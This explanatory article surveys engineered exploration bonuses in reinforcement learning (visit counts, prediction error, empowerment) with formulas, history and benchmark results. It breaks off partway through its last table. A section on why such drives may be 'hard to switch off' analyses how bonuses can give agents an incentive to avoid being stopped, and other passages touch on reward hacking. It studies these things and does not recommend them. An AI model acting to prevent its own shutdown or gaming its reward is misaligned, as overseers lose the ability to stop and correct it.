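# Empowerment and curiosity bonuses as engineered drives in reinforcement learning

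## What an engineered drive is and how it enters an agent's reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number that usually comes from the task, such as points in a game or a 1 when a robot reaches the right room. An engineered drive is a bonus that some designers add to this reward to make the agent seek something whatever its task. The agent may receive this bonus for visiting situations it has rarely seen, for meeting something it failed to predict, or for reaching places from which it can do many different things.

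Engineered drives help agents learn tasks that they can't learn by plain trial and error. But an agent that seeks surprise can get stuck watching a source of random noise, and an agent that seeks options can end up never using any of them. Some people also worry that these drives are hard to switch off once an agent has them.

### States, rewards and returns

Murphy (2024) describes the basic loop in *Reinforcement Learning*. At each step, the environment is in some state, such as the position of every piece on a board. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. It can be a simple lookup table or a large neural network, and training adjusts it to increase the total reward.

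Many tasks come in episodes. An episode runs from a starting state until the agent enters a terminal state, such as the end of a game. Mathematically, a terminal state leads only back to itself and gives zero reward, so the agent receives no more reward after reaching it.

The return is the sum of all rewards from a given moment onward, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

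The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, γ is 0.99 and the only reward is 1, given at the end of the route. An agent that gets there in 15 steps has a return of 0.86, and one that needs 17 steps has a return of 0.84, so the faster route is better. We can also interpret 1 − γ as a constant chance that the interaction ends at the next step. An agent with γ = 0.95 therefore behaves as if it had about 20 steps left.

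The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy. Murphy illustrates this with a column of three ordinary cells and a terminal cell at each end. Entering the bottom terminal cell gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. When the discount factor γ is 0, only the cell next to the goal has any value, because the agent ignores everything beyond its next step. When γ = 1, going up and going down from the middle cell are equally good, since the agent can still reach the goal later. When γ = 0.9, the cells have values of 1, 0.9 and 0.81 from the bottom up, so the agent moves straight down.

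Value spreads backwards from rewards in this way only after the agent has found a reward. This makes it hard to learn from sparse rewards, which arrive only after a long and specific sequence of actions. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) gives the example of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent has to move between rooms and scores only when it finds an object or reaches the exit. Standard agents explore by occasionally taking a random action instead of the one that looks best. This works when almost every action earns something. In a sparse game, no action looks better than any other at the start, and random moves almost never reach the first reward. If a task needs 20 correct moves in a row, with four possible moves each time, a random player succeeds about once in a trillion attempts.

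Designers can write intermediate rewards by hand, but Aubret and colleagues point out that this takes expert knowledge and often produces unexpected errors. In a navigation task, for example, designing a good local reward requires knowing the shortest path to the goal, which is what the agent is supposed to find. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add that a badly designed reward can lead to reward hacking, in which the agent collects the reward without doing what the designer meant. A bonus that does not refer to the task does not require this expert knowledge.

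### Adding the bonus

The usual form, as in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), is a weighted sum:

r = r_ext + β r_int

The extrinsic reward, r_ext, comes from the task or environment. The intrinsic reward, r_int, is a bonus that the agent's own software computes from the agent's experience. The bonus weight, β, sets how much the bonus counts relative to the extrinsic reward. At β = 0.01, 100 units of bonus count as much as one unit of extrinsic reward. At β = 0, the agent is an ordinary reinforcement learner.

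Versions of the formula treat the weight differently. In *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it can shrink during training. In *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022) put a weight on each term and allow either weight to be zero, so an agent can also learn from the bonus alone.

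The learning algorithm optimizes the sum of the task reward and the weighted bonus, so it treats future bonuses like future task rewards. This can change which policy is best. For example, if a room gives an agent with γ = 0.99 a weighted bonus of 0.02 at every step, without end, staying there is worth 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2. If finishing the task gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, the best policy for the combined reward is never to finish. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* notes that adding a bonus alters the original problem, and that a bonus that persists may bias the trained policy away from the best solution to the task. A small β makes this less likely, but it also makes the bonus less useful for finding the task reward.

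Aubret and colleagues (2022) define an extrinsic reward as one that comes from a fixed function of the environment, regardless of what the agent has experienced before. A key in a game is worth the same points to a beginner and to a veteran, while a novelty bonus for the room with the key falls as the agent returns to it. Hunger is extrinsic by this definition, even though it arises inside the body, because the point of acting on it is to obtain food. Bonuses for control over the future are harder to classify. Given an exact model of the environment, the amount of control available in a state is a fixed number, however often the agent has been there. The bonus depends on experience only because the agent usually has to learn the model.

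### Entropy and mutual information

Several of these bonuses use two quantities from information theory. Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none.

Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. It is the uncertainty about X that goes away, on average, when one learns Y:

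I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

The last term is the entropy of X that remains once Y is known. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to set a light switch up or down. If the lamp always matches the switch, seeing the lamp reveals the switch's position, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If the lamp matches the switch nine times in ten, the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. If the lamp flickers at random, independently of the switch, it is zero.

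A lamp that flickers at random, whatever the agent does, still has a full bit of entropy. A bonus for unpredictability would keep rewarding the agent for watching it, while a bonus for control would give no reward.

### Rarity, prediction error and control

Most of the bonuses fall into three families. Rarity bonuses reward the agent for reaching states it has seldom visited, and the simplest of them count visits. Prediction-error bonuses reward the agent for errors made by a forward model, a learned predictor of what the agent will observe next. A close relative, information gain, rewards the agent for how much the model learns from an observation. Control bonuses reward empowerment, the largest mutual information that the agent could create between its actions and its later observations. Communication engineers call this quantity channel capacity. An agent has 2 bits of empowerment if its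 four actions lead reliably to four different rooms, and none if they all lead to the same room.

In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) compared bonuses for rarity, information gain and empowerment in one small grid world. The grid had walls, ice on which moves had random results, and lava that ended the episode. The rarity bonus was the negative logarithm of a state's share of all visits. In base 2, a state with half the visits would give a bonus of 1, and a state with one visit in a thousand would give about 10. Each agent ran for 10,000 steps, in five rounds, with its bonus as the only reward.

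The agent that sought information gain discovered the most states, but it often died because it kept returning to the ice to improve its predictions and slid into the lava. The empowerment agent stayed at its starting state and never died, probably in part because its model treats every outcome of an untried action as equally likely, which makes unexplored cells appear to offer no control. A second empowerment agent, which learned its own representation of the grid from images, explored the corner room where it began but never got through the gap leading out. Adding information gain to empowerment gave the simpler agent the most discoveries per death. The grid is tiny, so the differences in the agents' behavior matter more than the numbers.

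### Where the word "drive" comes from

According to *A History of Human Motivation Theories* (Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci, 2019), the psychologist Robert Woodworth borrowed the word "drive" from engineering, where a machine's drive is "the supply of energy that puts it in motion". In 1943 Clark Hull built a theory around drives, which he traced to four bodily needs: food, water, sex and the avoidance of pain. In his theory, an unmet need creates a state of arousal, and an animal repeats whatever behaviour reduces that arousal.

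The theory could not explain some of what animals do, and part of the evidence was older than the theory. Ryan and colleagues recount that rats in a 1930 study crossed an electrified grid to reach an unfamiliar part of a maze, and that monkeys in a 1953 study learned to solve problems just for the chance to look around. Psychologists first responded by adding drives for exploration, manipulation and avoiding boredom. But these had no bodily deficit behind them and did not clearly reduce anything, so they did not fit the theory's idea of a drive. White (1959), in *Motivation reconsidered*, proposed instead that animals and people are motivated by competence, taking satisfaction in affecting their surroundings and getting better at it. Empowerment formalizes a closely related idea.

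Curiosity has a separate history. *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity* (Kidd and Hayden, 2015) describes how Daniel Berlyne distinguished perceptual curiosity, which draws animals to new stimuli and fades with exposure, from epistemic curiosity, the mainly human desire for knowledge. It also describes an experiment in which people chose between images that paid out at different rates and favoured unfamiliar ones, even though novelty had no bearing on the payout. The researchers could express this bias as a bonus for novelty, which is close to the formula engineers use.

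An engineered drive differs from hunger in what happens after it has had its effect. Later researchers put Hull's idea into mathematical form. For example, *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* defines the drive as a measure of how far the body is from a setpoint, and the reward for an outcome as the reduction in that measure. In the simplest case, an animal 40 units of water below its setpoint gets a reward of 20 from a drink that supplies 20 units. An animal already at the setpoint gets a reward of −20 from the same drink. The need returns as the body uses up its water.

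The basic bonuses have no setpoint. A count of visits over the agent's whole life never falls, so a familiar state never becomes new again, and more empowerment never lowers the reward. The analogy with intrinsic motivation is also limited. *The Emerging Neuroscience of Intrinsic Motivation* reports that Harlow's monkeys played less with mechanical puzzles of their own accord once they were rewarded for playing. In the formula, the task reward and the bonus are added together, so a larger task reward does not change the bonus.

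### Bonuses in training and bonuses in planning

A bonus usually acts only during training. The training program computes it at each step, adds it to the task reward and adjusts the policy. The finished policy maps states to actions without computing the bonus. Deleting the bonus from the code after training therefore doesn't change how the agent acts, because any effect it had is already in the policy.

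The alternative is a planner that works while the agent acts, which Murphy covers under decision-time planning. The planner uses a model of the environment to simulate several courses of action. It adds the predicted bonus to the predicted task reward for each one, takes the first step of the best, and then plans again. Every decision includes the bonus, so deleting it can change the next action. Agents that keep learning while in use fall in between, because a bonus that is still part of their reward continues to change their policy.

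### Three meanings of "hard to switch off"

The claim that such a drive is hard to switch off can mean that its bonus never runs out, which can be checked by tracking the bonus in an environment that does not change. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proves results for an agent that can keep a display running that shows random colours and a digit its buttons partly control. A count-based bonus for what the agent observes falls towards zero on average, whatever the agent does, although the total grows without limit. A surprise bonus continues to reward the random colours. An empowerment bonus continues to give half a bit per interaction, because the buttons never stop working.

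The claim can also mean that the behaviour continues after the bonus is removed. The test is to set β to zero after training and watch what the agent does. Psychologists have an older version, called extinction, in which they stop the reinforcement and see whether the behaviour dies away. Harlow noted that his monkeys' urge to manipulate objects was highly resistant to extinction. Designers often want an agent's behaviour to persist. In a second experiment, Mantiuk and colleagues trained agents on bonuses alone and then tested them in new grids with only task rewards, to see how much of the earlier learning carried over. Persistence becomes a fault when the agent keeps exploring after exploration has stopped being useful.

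Most seriously, the claim can mean that the agent acts to avoid being stopped. All reward, including the bonus, ends in a terminal state. An agent that expects 2 more units of bonus therefore loses them if the episode ends early, and it has a reason to prevent that if it can. For this to happen, the agent's actions must be able to affect the stop, and it must either have met such stops in training or have a model that predicts them. If the episode ends at a fixed time whatever the agent does, no action can gain it more steps, so training cannot reinforce resistance. In the grid of ice and lava, the simpler empowerment agent avoided the cells that ended its episodes, although it received no reward for surviving. It did so by staying where it started, which is weak evidence that it would work to prevent a shutdown.

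## Bonuses that count visits

The simplest rarity bonus shrinks as the number of visits to a state rises. It comes from a statistical argument about how long to keep trying an uncertain choice, rather than from an attempt to imitate curiosity.

### Optimism under uncertainty

The argument starts with the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a slot machine has several arms that each pay out at their own unknown average rate. A player who always pulls the arm with the best average so far may abandon a better arm after a few unlucky pulls, but sampling every arm forever wastes pulls on bad ones.

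*An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* (Strehl and Littman, 2008) describes a compromise in which the player works out a confidence interval for each arm, a range that very probably contains the arm's true average, and pulls the arm whose range reaches highest. This is optimism under uncertainty, because the player treats each arm as if its average were at the top of its range. If the chosen arm is that good, the player wins more, and if it isn't, the extra pulls narrow its range until another arm's range reaches higher.

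Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016), in *#Exploration*, give a well-known formula for the score of an arm:

score = average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of pulls and n is the number of pulls of that arm. Suppose arm A has averaged 0.6 over 100 pulls and arm B has averaged 0.5 over 4 pulls. Arm A scores 0.90 and arm B scores 2.02, so the player pulls B. If B continues to average 0.5, the player returns to A once B has about 58 pulls in total.

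In reinforcement learning, actions also change the agent's state, so the agent may have to cross familiar ground to reach something uncertain. Strehl and Littman handle this with an algorithm called MBIE-EB, short for model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus. The agent records how often it has taken each action in each state, n(s,a), along with the rewards and next states that followed. From these records it estimates the average reward, R̂, and the probability of each next state, T̂. It then solves for Q(s,a), the value of taking action a in state s:

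Q(s,a) = R̂(s,a) + γ Σ T̂(s′|s,a) max Q(s′,a′) + β/√n(s,a)

The middle term is the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. That value includes bonuses, so a poorly known state raises the value of every action that leads towards it, even from many steps away. An untried action has no data to average, so the agent gives it the highest value possible, which is 1/(1 − γ) when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

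The square root appears because the uncertainty in an average falls with the square root of the number of samples, so four times as many visits halve the uncertainty. If the bonus falls much faster than that, the agent may explore too little. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2009 proof by Kolter and Ng that no bonus as small as β/n can guarantee near-optimal learning.

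Strehl and Littman prove that, with high probability, an MBIE-EB agent acts almost optimally on all but a limited number of steps. The limit grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions. The bad steps can come at any time, since the agent may take a very long time to reach some part of its environment and will make mistakes when it gets there. Theorists still build on bonuses based on visit counts. The UCB-VI algorithm in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses them, and one version also uses the variance of outcomes to tighten the confidence bounds.

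### How the bonus runs out

With β = 1, the bonus is 1 at the first visit, 0.1 at the hundredth and 0.01 at the ten-thousandth. The total over T visits is roughly 2√T, so the agent collects about 199 over 10,000 visits, or 0.02 per visit, and about 1,999 over a million visits, or 0.002 per visit. The total keeps growing, but the average per visit approaches zero.

The decline in the bonus matters for an agent that discounts the future. With γ = 0.99, an agent that stays in a state it has already visited 10,000 times can expect at most 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1 more unit of bonus. After a million visits, it can expect at most 0.1. The constant bonus in the earlier example would still be worth 2. The total bonus over an endless run does not predict the agent's behaviour. In the display example of Viteri and colleagues, that total is infinite for every policy, so it favours none of them.

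In the version of MBIE-EB used in the proof, the agent stops updating its records for an action after m tries, which keeps the analysis manageable but means the bonus never falls below β/√m. Once every count has reached m, the bonus is the same everywhere and gives the agent no reason to prefer one state to another. Strehl and Littman found in experiments that a very large or infinite m worked better, if computation time is ignored.

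### Counting when almost every image is new

A table of counts works when the agent sees the same states repeatedly, but an agent that learns from images rarely does. If an enemy on the screen moves by one pixel, the image is a new state with a count of zero. Every state then earns the same maximum bonus, which gives the agent no direction. The problem is worse in continuous spaces, where the probability of visiting exactly the same state twice can be zero (*Information-Based Exploration via Random Features for Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

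Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with an estimate that they call a pseudo-count. They start from a density model, a program that assigns a probability to each state based on the states it has seen so far. Let ρ be the probability of a state just before the agent sees it, and ρ′ the probability just after the model has learned from it. If the model were simply counting, with n visits to this state out of N in total, the two probabilities would be:

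ρ = n/N and ρ′ = (n + 1)/(N + 1)

The first equation gives N = n/ρ. Putting this into the second and solving for n gives the pseudo-count:

n = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose a density model gives a state probability ρ = 0.1 before one more observation of it and ρ′ = 0.12 after. The pseudo-count is then n = 0.1 × 0.88 / 0.02 = 4.4, equivalent to seeing the state 4.4 times in 44 observations. If ρ′ were only 0.101, the pseudo-count would be about 90, because one more observation barely raises the probability of a familiar state. The density model gives similar images similar probabilities, so a new image that resembles old ones gets a high pseudo-count.

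Bellemare and colleagues tested pseudo-counts on the Atari game *Freeway*, in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and then rose in step with later crossings, even though the cars were in different places each time. It remained only a fraction of the true count, which reached 1,285.

For the method to work, observing a state must never lower the probability that the density model assigns to it. According to *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), which uses neural networks as the density model, the model's learning rate must also decay over time. Otherwise the bonus may not shrink to zero. If a model always moves its probabilities 1% of the way towards the latest observation, the formula gives a pseudo-count of about 10 for a state that makes up a tenth of the agent's experience, whether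 the agent has visited it a thousand times or a million.

Hashing is a simpler alternative. Tang and colleagues turn each image into a short code and count the codes. In their basic version, the program computes k randomly weighted sums of the pixels and records only whether each sum is positive or negative. Similar images usually get the same code, so they share a count. With k = 16 there are 65,536 possible codes. A small k lumps together states that the agent should distinguish, and a large k brings back the problem of codes that occur only once. Tang and colleagues also trained a neural network to produce the codes. After 50 million steps on the game *Frostbite*, an agent with these learned codes scored 5,214 on average, compared with 2,869 for the same agent without a bonus.

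### Montezuma's Revenge

*Montezuma's Revenge* became the standard test for these bonuses because its rewards are sparse. The player moves an explorer through a pyramid whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps. To earn the first points, according to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the player must climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole and then a platform, climb down another ladder, jump over an enemy, and climb a third ladder to reach a key. DQN, a neural network that learned many other Atari games by trial and error, scored 0 after 200 million frames.

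Bellemare and colleagues added a bonus of 0.05/√(n + 0.01) to an improved version of DQN, where n is the pseudo-count. A completely new state earned 0.5, and a state with a pseudo-count of 4.4 earned about 0.024. Within 50 million frames, the agent had learned to move through 15 of the 24 rooms in the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*. One run reached 6,600 points by 100 million frames, more than any earlier published agent. The bonus also led to much faster progress on *Venture*, another of the five hard games they chose.

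On this game, the best hashing agent of Tang and colleagues averaged 238 points, against 3,439 for the pseudo-count agent. On *Frostbite*, the pseudo-count agent scored 1,450, well below the hashing agent. The agents also used different learning algorithms, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the counting method.

### Lifetime and episodic counts

The bonuses described so far are lifetime bonuses, which depend on everything the agent has seen in training. This works when every episode takes place in the same environment. If each episode has a new map, the top-left corner may be familiar from earlier maps and still contain the goal this time. An episodic bonus counts only the visits in the current episode and starts from zero in the next one.

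In *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023) compared global and episodic bonuses in a game where the agent had to cross several rooms with lava walls and got a reward only at the goal. Both bonuses counted the agent's visits to each position on the map. The table shows the average reward over five runs.

| Different maps in training | Lifetime bonus | Episodic bonus |
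|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| A new map every episode | 0.00 | 0.87 |

On a single fixed map with many dead ends, the lifetime bonus scored 0.96 and the episodic bonus 0.10. An agent that has time for only one corridor per episode earns the same episodic bonus in every corridor, so it has no reason to switch. A lifetime bonus shrinks in the corridors the agent has already tried, giving it a reason to try others. When the bonuses counted the game's text messages, such as "The door opens!", instead of positions, the lifetime bonus scored 0.99 even with a new map every episode, because the same messages mark progress on every map.

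An episodic bonus does not run out over training. Suppose a map has 100 cells and the agent visits each of them once per episode. A bonus of 1 for each cell's first visit in an episode totals 100 in every episode. A lifetime bonus of 1/√N, where N is the cell's visit count over all episodes, also totals 100 in the first episode, but only 0.1 in the millionth. The episodic bonus lasts because the program resets the counts each episode. Without resets, the agent would earn no more of it after visiting every cell once.

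NovelD, a method from 2021, combines lifetime and per-episode memory. In *BeBold* (2020), an early version, the agent earns a bonus for stepping from well-explored states into less-visited ones. The bonus is 1/N for the state it enters minus 1/N for the state it leaves, where N is the lifetime visit count, and negative values are set to zero. Stepping from a state with 100 visits to one with 2 earns 0.49, and stepping back earns nothing. The agent can earn the bonus for a state only once per episode. In practice, NovelD estimates the lifetime part with random network distillation, a prediction-error method. The bonus shrinks over training as the lifetime part does.

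Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, found that NovelD and two similar methods failed to learn without their episodic counts. But an episodic count has the same weakness as a lifetime count when every observation is different. In one set of games, the observations included a clock, so every state was new and NovelD performed poorly. Their own method, E3B, first trains a network to guess which action the agent took from the observations before and after it. The network has little use for details that the agent can't affect, such as a clock, so it tends to drop them. E3B then compares the resulting list of features, φ, with those from earlier in the episode:

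bonus = φᵀC⁻¹φ

In E3B, the matrix C summarizes the feature vectors seen so far in the episode, and the bonus is large when the current state's feature vector φ points in a direction that few of them share. If each state had its own separate feature, the bonus would be about 1/N, where N is the number of visits to that state in the episode. E3B did better than the other methods across 16 tasks, and a version that kept its memory across episodes did significantly worse than E3B.

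When Henaff and colleagues later combined E3B's episodic bonus with lifetime bonuses, multiplying the two worked better than adding them. They suggest that the lifetime bonus shrinks during training, so the episodic bonus comes to dominate the sum. Some programs divide a bonus by a running estimate of its standard deviation, which partly cancels the decline of a lifetime bonus.

Seurin, Strub and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Do What Doesn't Matter*, object that counting states pushes an agent to search exhaustively, whether or not the new states are useful. They reward the agent when an action that rarely has any effect, such as picking up an object, does have one. The bonus depends on the share of attempts that have an effect, so it does not shrink just because the agent has tried the action many times.

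### When the bonus runs out too early

A bonus that fades with repeated visits can also disappear before the agent has finished exploring. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, call this detachment and illustrate it with an agent that starts each episode between two mazes. The agent explores half of the west maze, using up the bonus there. Random variation then takes it into the east maze, which also offers plenty of bonus, and it explores that maze completely. By then its neural network has lost much of what it learned about the west maze. The unexplored half of the west maze still offers a high bonus, but the path to it no longer offers any, so the agent has no bonus to follow back. Even if the bonus grew back over time, the same thing could happen again.

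MBIE-EB would be less vulnerable, because its agent keeps a complete table and plans with it, so the bonus at the edge of the unexplored half would still raise the value of the path there. Most agents that learn from images instead receive the bonus only after they reach a state, and they have to remember the way.

Ecoffet and colleagues also describe derailment, in which the agent has found a promising state but can't get back to it. A single random exploratory move can take it off a long, precise route.

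Go-Explore addresses both problems by storing the places it has reached. In the version for Atari games, the program shrinks each image to a grid of 11 by 8 grey pixels and treats images with the same grid as one cell. It keeps an archive of cells, with the best route to each. It then repeatedly picks a cell, returns to it without any random actions, explores from there, and adds any new cells to the archive. It can return by restoring a saved state of the game. The program is more likely to pick cells with few visits, but every cell has some chance of selection. Visit counts therefore guide the search without entering the agent's reward. A neural network then learns to play from the highest-scoring routes.

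In *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020), Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*. The best earlier result under the same test conditions was 11,618, and the average human score was 4,753. When the cells, which Go-Explore uses to group similar states, also recorded the game character's position, room, level and keys, the average rose to about 1.7 million, above the human record of 1.2 million.

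These scores don't show that detachment held earlier agents back, because Go-Explore also restores saved games and learns from its own recordings. The evidence for derailment is more direct. In a simulated task, a robot arm had to put an object on a shelf. A count-based agent that used the same cells as Go-Explore never earned the task reward, even after a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used to explore. In all 20 of its runs, the agent got its gripper around the object at least once. In 18 of them, it did so less than a tenth as often as it touched the object, although the cells for grasping often still had some of the highest bonuses. The agent couldn't repeat the grasp reliably enough to collect them.

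## Bonuses that pay for prediction error

Visit counts record where an agent has been, but not what it learned there. An agent that has opened a hundred identical doors has little to learn from the next one, even in a room it has never entered. Prediction-error bonuses account for this because they depend on how well the agent's model predicts what happens.

### Schmidhuber's proposal

Schmidhuber (1991), in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, proposed a system of this kind, and a second paper from the same year, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, summarizes how it works. A controller chooses actions, and a world model predicts what the agent will observe next. One training step goes as follows:

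1. The agent observes the current state, and the controller picks an action.
2. The model predicts the next observation from the state and the action.
3. The agent acts and observes what actually happens.
4. The program compares the prediction with the observation and gives the controller the difference as a bonus.
5. The model adjusts so that it will make a smaller mistake next time, and the controller adjusts to earn more bonus.

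Suppose a button always turns on a lamp. The model first predicts a brightness of 0.5, on a scale from 0 (off) to 1 (on). The lamp comes on, so the squared error is 0.25, and that is the bonus. If each update moves the prediction halfway to the truth, the next two predictions are 0.75 and 0.875, and the bonuses are 0.0625 and about 0.016. The total bonus never exceeds 1/3, however often the agent presses the button. A count-based bonus of 1/√n, where n is the number of presses so far, also shrinks, but its total grows without limit.

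Once the model has mastered a situation, the controller receives no bonus there and moves on to situations that the model still predicts badly, which Schmidhuber described as boredom. Any sensible reinforcement-learning algorithm can train the controller on this bonus. Schmidhuber also saw that the scheme would fail where outcomes are random, and proposed rewarding the model's improvement instead of its error.

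### The intrinsic curiosity module

The scheme is harder to apply to images. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. No model can predict where every leaf will be, so an agent that earns a bonus for errors in predicting pixels could watch the leaves forever, although they don't affect it. Ideally, the bonus would depend on things the agent controls and things that can affect it, such as a car driven by someone else, but not on the leaves.

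Their intrinsic curiosity module tries to achieve this by training two models together. An inverse model looks at two successive observations and guesses which action the agent took between them. To do so, it turns each observation into a list of 288 numbers, called features and written φ. A forward model takes the features of the current observation, along with the action, and predicts the features of the next one. The bonus is the forward model's error:

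r_int = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

φ̂(s′) is the prediction, φ(s′) is the list of features the agent actually gets, and η sets the scale. The double bars and the square mean that the program squares each feature's error and adds the results.

When the agent turns right, the walls shift left in its view, which helps the inverse model predict the action. The leaves move the same way whatever the agent does, so encoding them doesn't help predict the action. If the features omit the leaves, the forward model doesn't have to predict them, and they produce no prediction error. The episodic method E3B also uses features learned with an inverse model.

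However, training the inverse model only encourages its features to record things that reveal the agent's own action. Another driver's car may be about to hit the agent without revealing anything about which action the agent just took. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) note in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that these features may therefore miss important things the agent can't immediately affect.

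Pathak and colleagues tested the module in VizDoom, a research version of the game *Doom*. The agent had to walk through nine connected rooms to find a vest, which gave the only reward. When the best route took about 270 steps, A3C, a standard learning algorithm, never found the vest on its own but scored 100% with the curiosity module. VIME, an information-gain bonus combined with a different algorithm, averaged 46%. When the best route took about 350 steps, the module succeeded in 66% of runs, which probably means two runs out of three. A3C alone and a version that used errors in predicting pixels both failed in every run.

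Pathak and colleagues then replaced 40% of the image with white noise in the 270-step task. The agent with the module still scored 100%, while the agent with the pixel bonus did much worse. These features should filter out such noise because it does not depend on the agent's actions, but random events that the agent triggers itself are harder to handle.

Pathak and colleagues also trained an agent on *Super Mario Bros.* without any reward from the game. It got through more than 30% of the first level and learned to kill or dodge enemies. They suggest that it learned to do this because an agent that dies early sees only a small part of the game, which soon becomes predictable.

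When they moved this agent to the third level without further training, it covered an average distance of 319. After more training there on the bonus alone, the average fell to 97. According to Pathak and colleagues, the agent could not get past a difficult point and already knew everything before it, so the bonus dropped almost to zero and the policy slowly degraded without reward to maintain it. If this is right, continuing to train after the bonus has nearly vanished can destroy the skills it produced.

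### Curiosity without a task

In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues removed the task reward from 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, and trained agents with only a forward model's prediction errors as reward. They used the game score only to measure what the agents had learned.

The study compared several ways of turning images into features. Prediction errors in raw pixels worked badly everywhere, while features from an inverse model and from a neural network with fixed random weights both worked well. Agents with inverse-model features outscored a random player in 75% of the Atari games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. The figures were slightly lower for most of training, at 71% and 67%. A random player is a weak baseline, and in some games the curious agents scored even lower.

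In *Breakout*, the player hits a ball at a wall of bricks and earns points for each brick it breaks. The pattern of remaining bricks gets more complicated as more of them break, so an agent that seeks prediction errors also earns points. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers often make new sights and rewards occur together. If so, curiosity may work less well in environments that nobody designed to be explored.

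In *Pong*, the curious agent's games became longer while its score levelled off, because the bonus led it to maximize the number of times the ball bounced rather than its score. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies became so long that the game's emulator stopped responding to the controls.

Experiments without a task reward need to handle death carefully. If dying ends the episode, any bonus that is always positive gives the agent a reason to survive. Burda and colleagues note that a constant reward of 1 for each step alive is enough to get a high score in *Breakout*. An always-negative bonus would make the agent end the game as fast as it could. To remove these incentives, they withheld the end-of-episode signal from the learning algorithm, so dying became an ordinary transition from the last screen of one game to the first screen of the next.

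The agents still learned to avoid dying, because a restart took them back to the opening of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. In *Breakout*, losing the last life brings back the full wall of bricks. Suppose an agent earns a bonus of 0.05 per step late in the game and 0.01 per step in the opening, and takes 100 steps to get back to where it was. With γ = 0.99, it loses about 2.5 units of discounted bonus by dying. This loss shrinks as the model learns to predict the late game. If each death led to an unfamiliar level instead, the agent could gain bonus by dying.

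These agents therefore learned to avoid an interruption even though they got no reward for survival and the interruption did not end their reward. This is weaker than resisting a shutdown, because they had met many restarts in training but never a stop that ended the bonus permanently. Burda and colleagues also note that earlier experiments without task rewards had neglected the effect of the end-of-episode signal. Some of the dodging in *Super Mario Bros.* may therefore have come from the advantage of staying alive.

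### Random network distillation

Networks with random weights are also the basis of a simpler bonus. Later in 2018, Burda, Edwards and colleagues, in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, replaced the forward model with a prediction task that has nothing to do with what happens next. Their method, RND for short, uses two neural networks. The target network starts with random weights and never changes. It turns each observation x into a list of numbers, f(x), that has no particular meaning. The predictor network trains on the agent's observations to produce the same list, and the bonus is its error:

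r_int = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

Neural networks usually make smaller errors on inputs that resemble those they trained on, so the error is large in a new room and small in a familiar one, much like a bonus based on visit counts. To check this, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on images of handwritten zeros mixed with varying numbers of images of another digit. Its error on new images of that digit was smaller when it had trained on more examples of the digit.

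Prediction errors can come from a lack of data, from randomness, from a model that is too simple, or from training that fails to find a good solution. Only errors from a lack of data indicate that a state is new. RND avoids errors from randomness because the target network always gives the same output for the same image, and errors from an overly simple model because designers can make the predictor large enough to copy the target. A predictor that copied the target perfectly on every image would give no bonus anywhere, but in the digit test ordinary training did not generalize that far.

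As in the large-scale study, a game over does not cut off the bonus. Burda and colleagues compare the agent to a player attempting a risky jump to reach a suspected secret room. If a game over ended all future bonus, the agent might be too cautious to try. Failing still has a drawback, because the agent must play through the familiar opening again. Game points, however, stop counting at a game over, because otherwise the agent could collect points near the start, die on purpose and repeat. The agent therefore estimates the values of future points and future bonus separately, with γ = 0.999 for points and 0.99 for the bonus.

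Burda and colleagues trained agents with the same learning algorithm, PPO, using either the RND bonus, a bonus for the forward model's errors, or no bonus. The table shows the agents' average final scores on six Atari games with sparse rewards.

| Game | No bonus | Forward-model error | RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gravitar* | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
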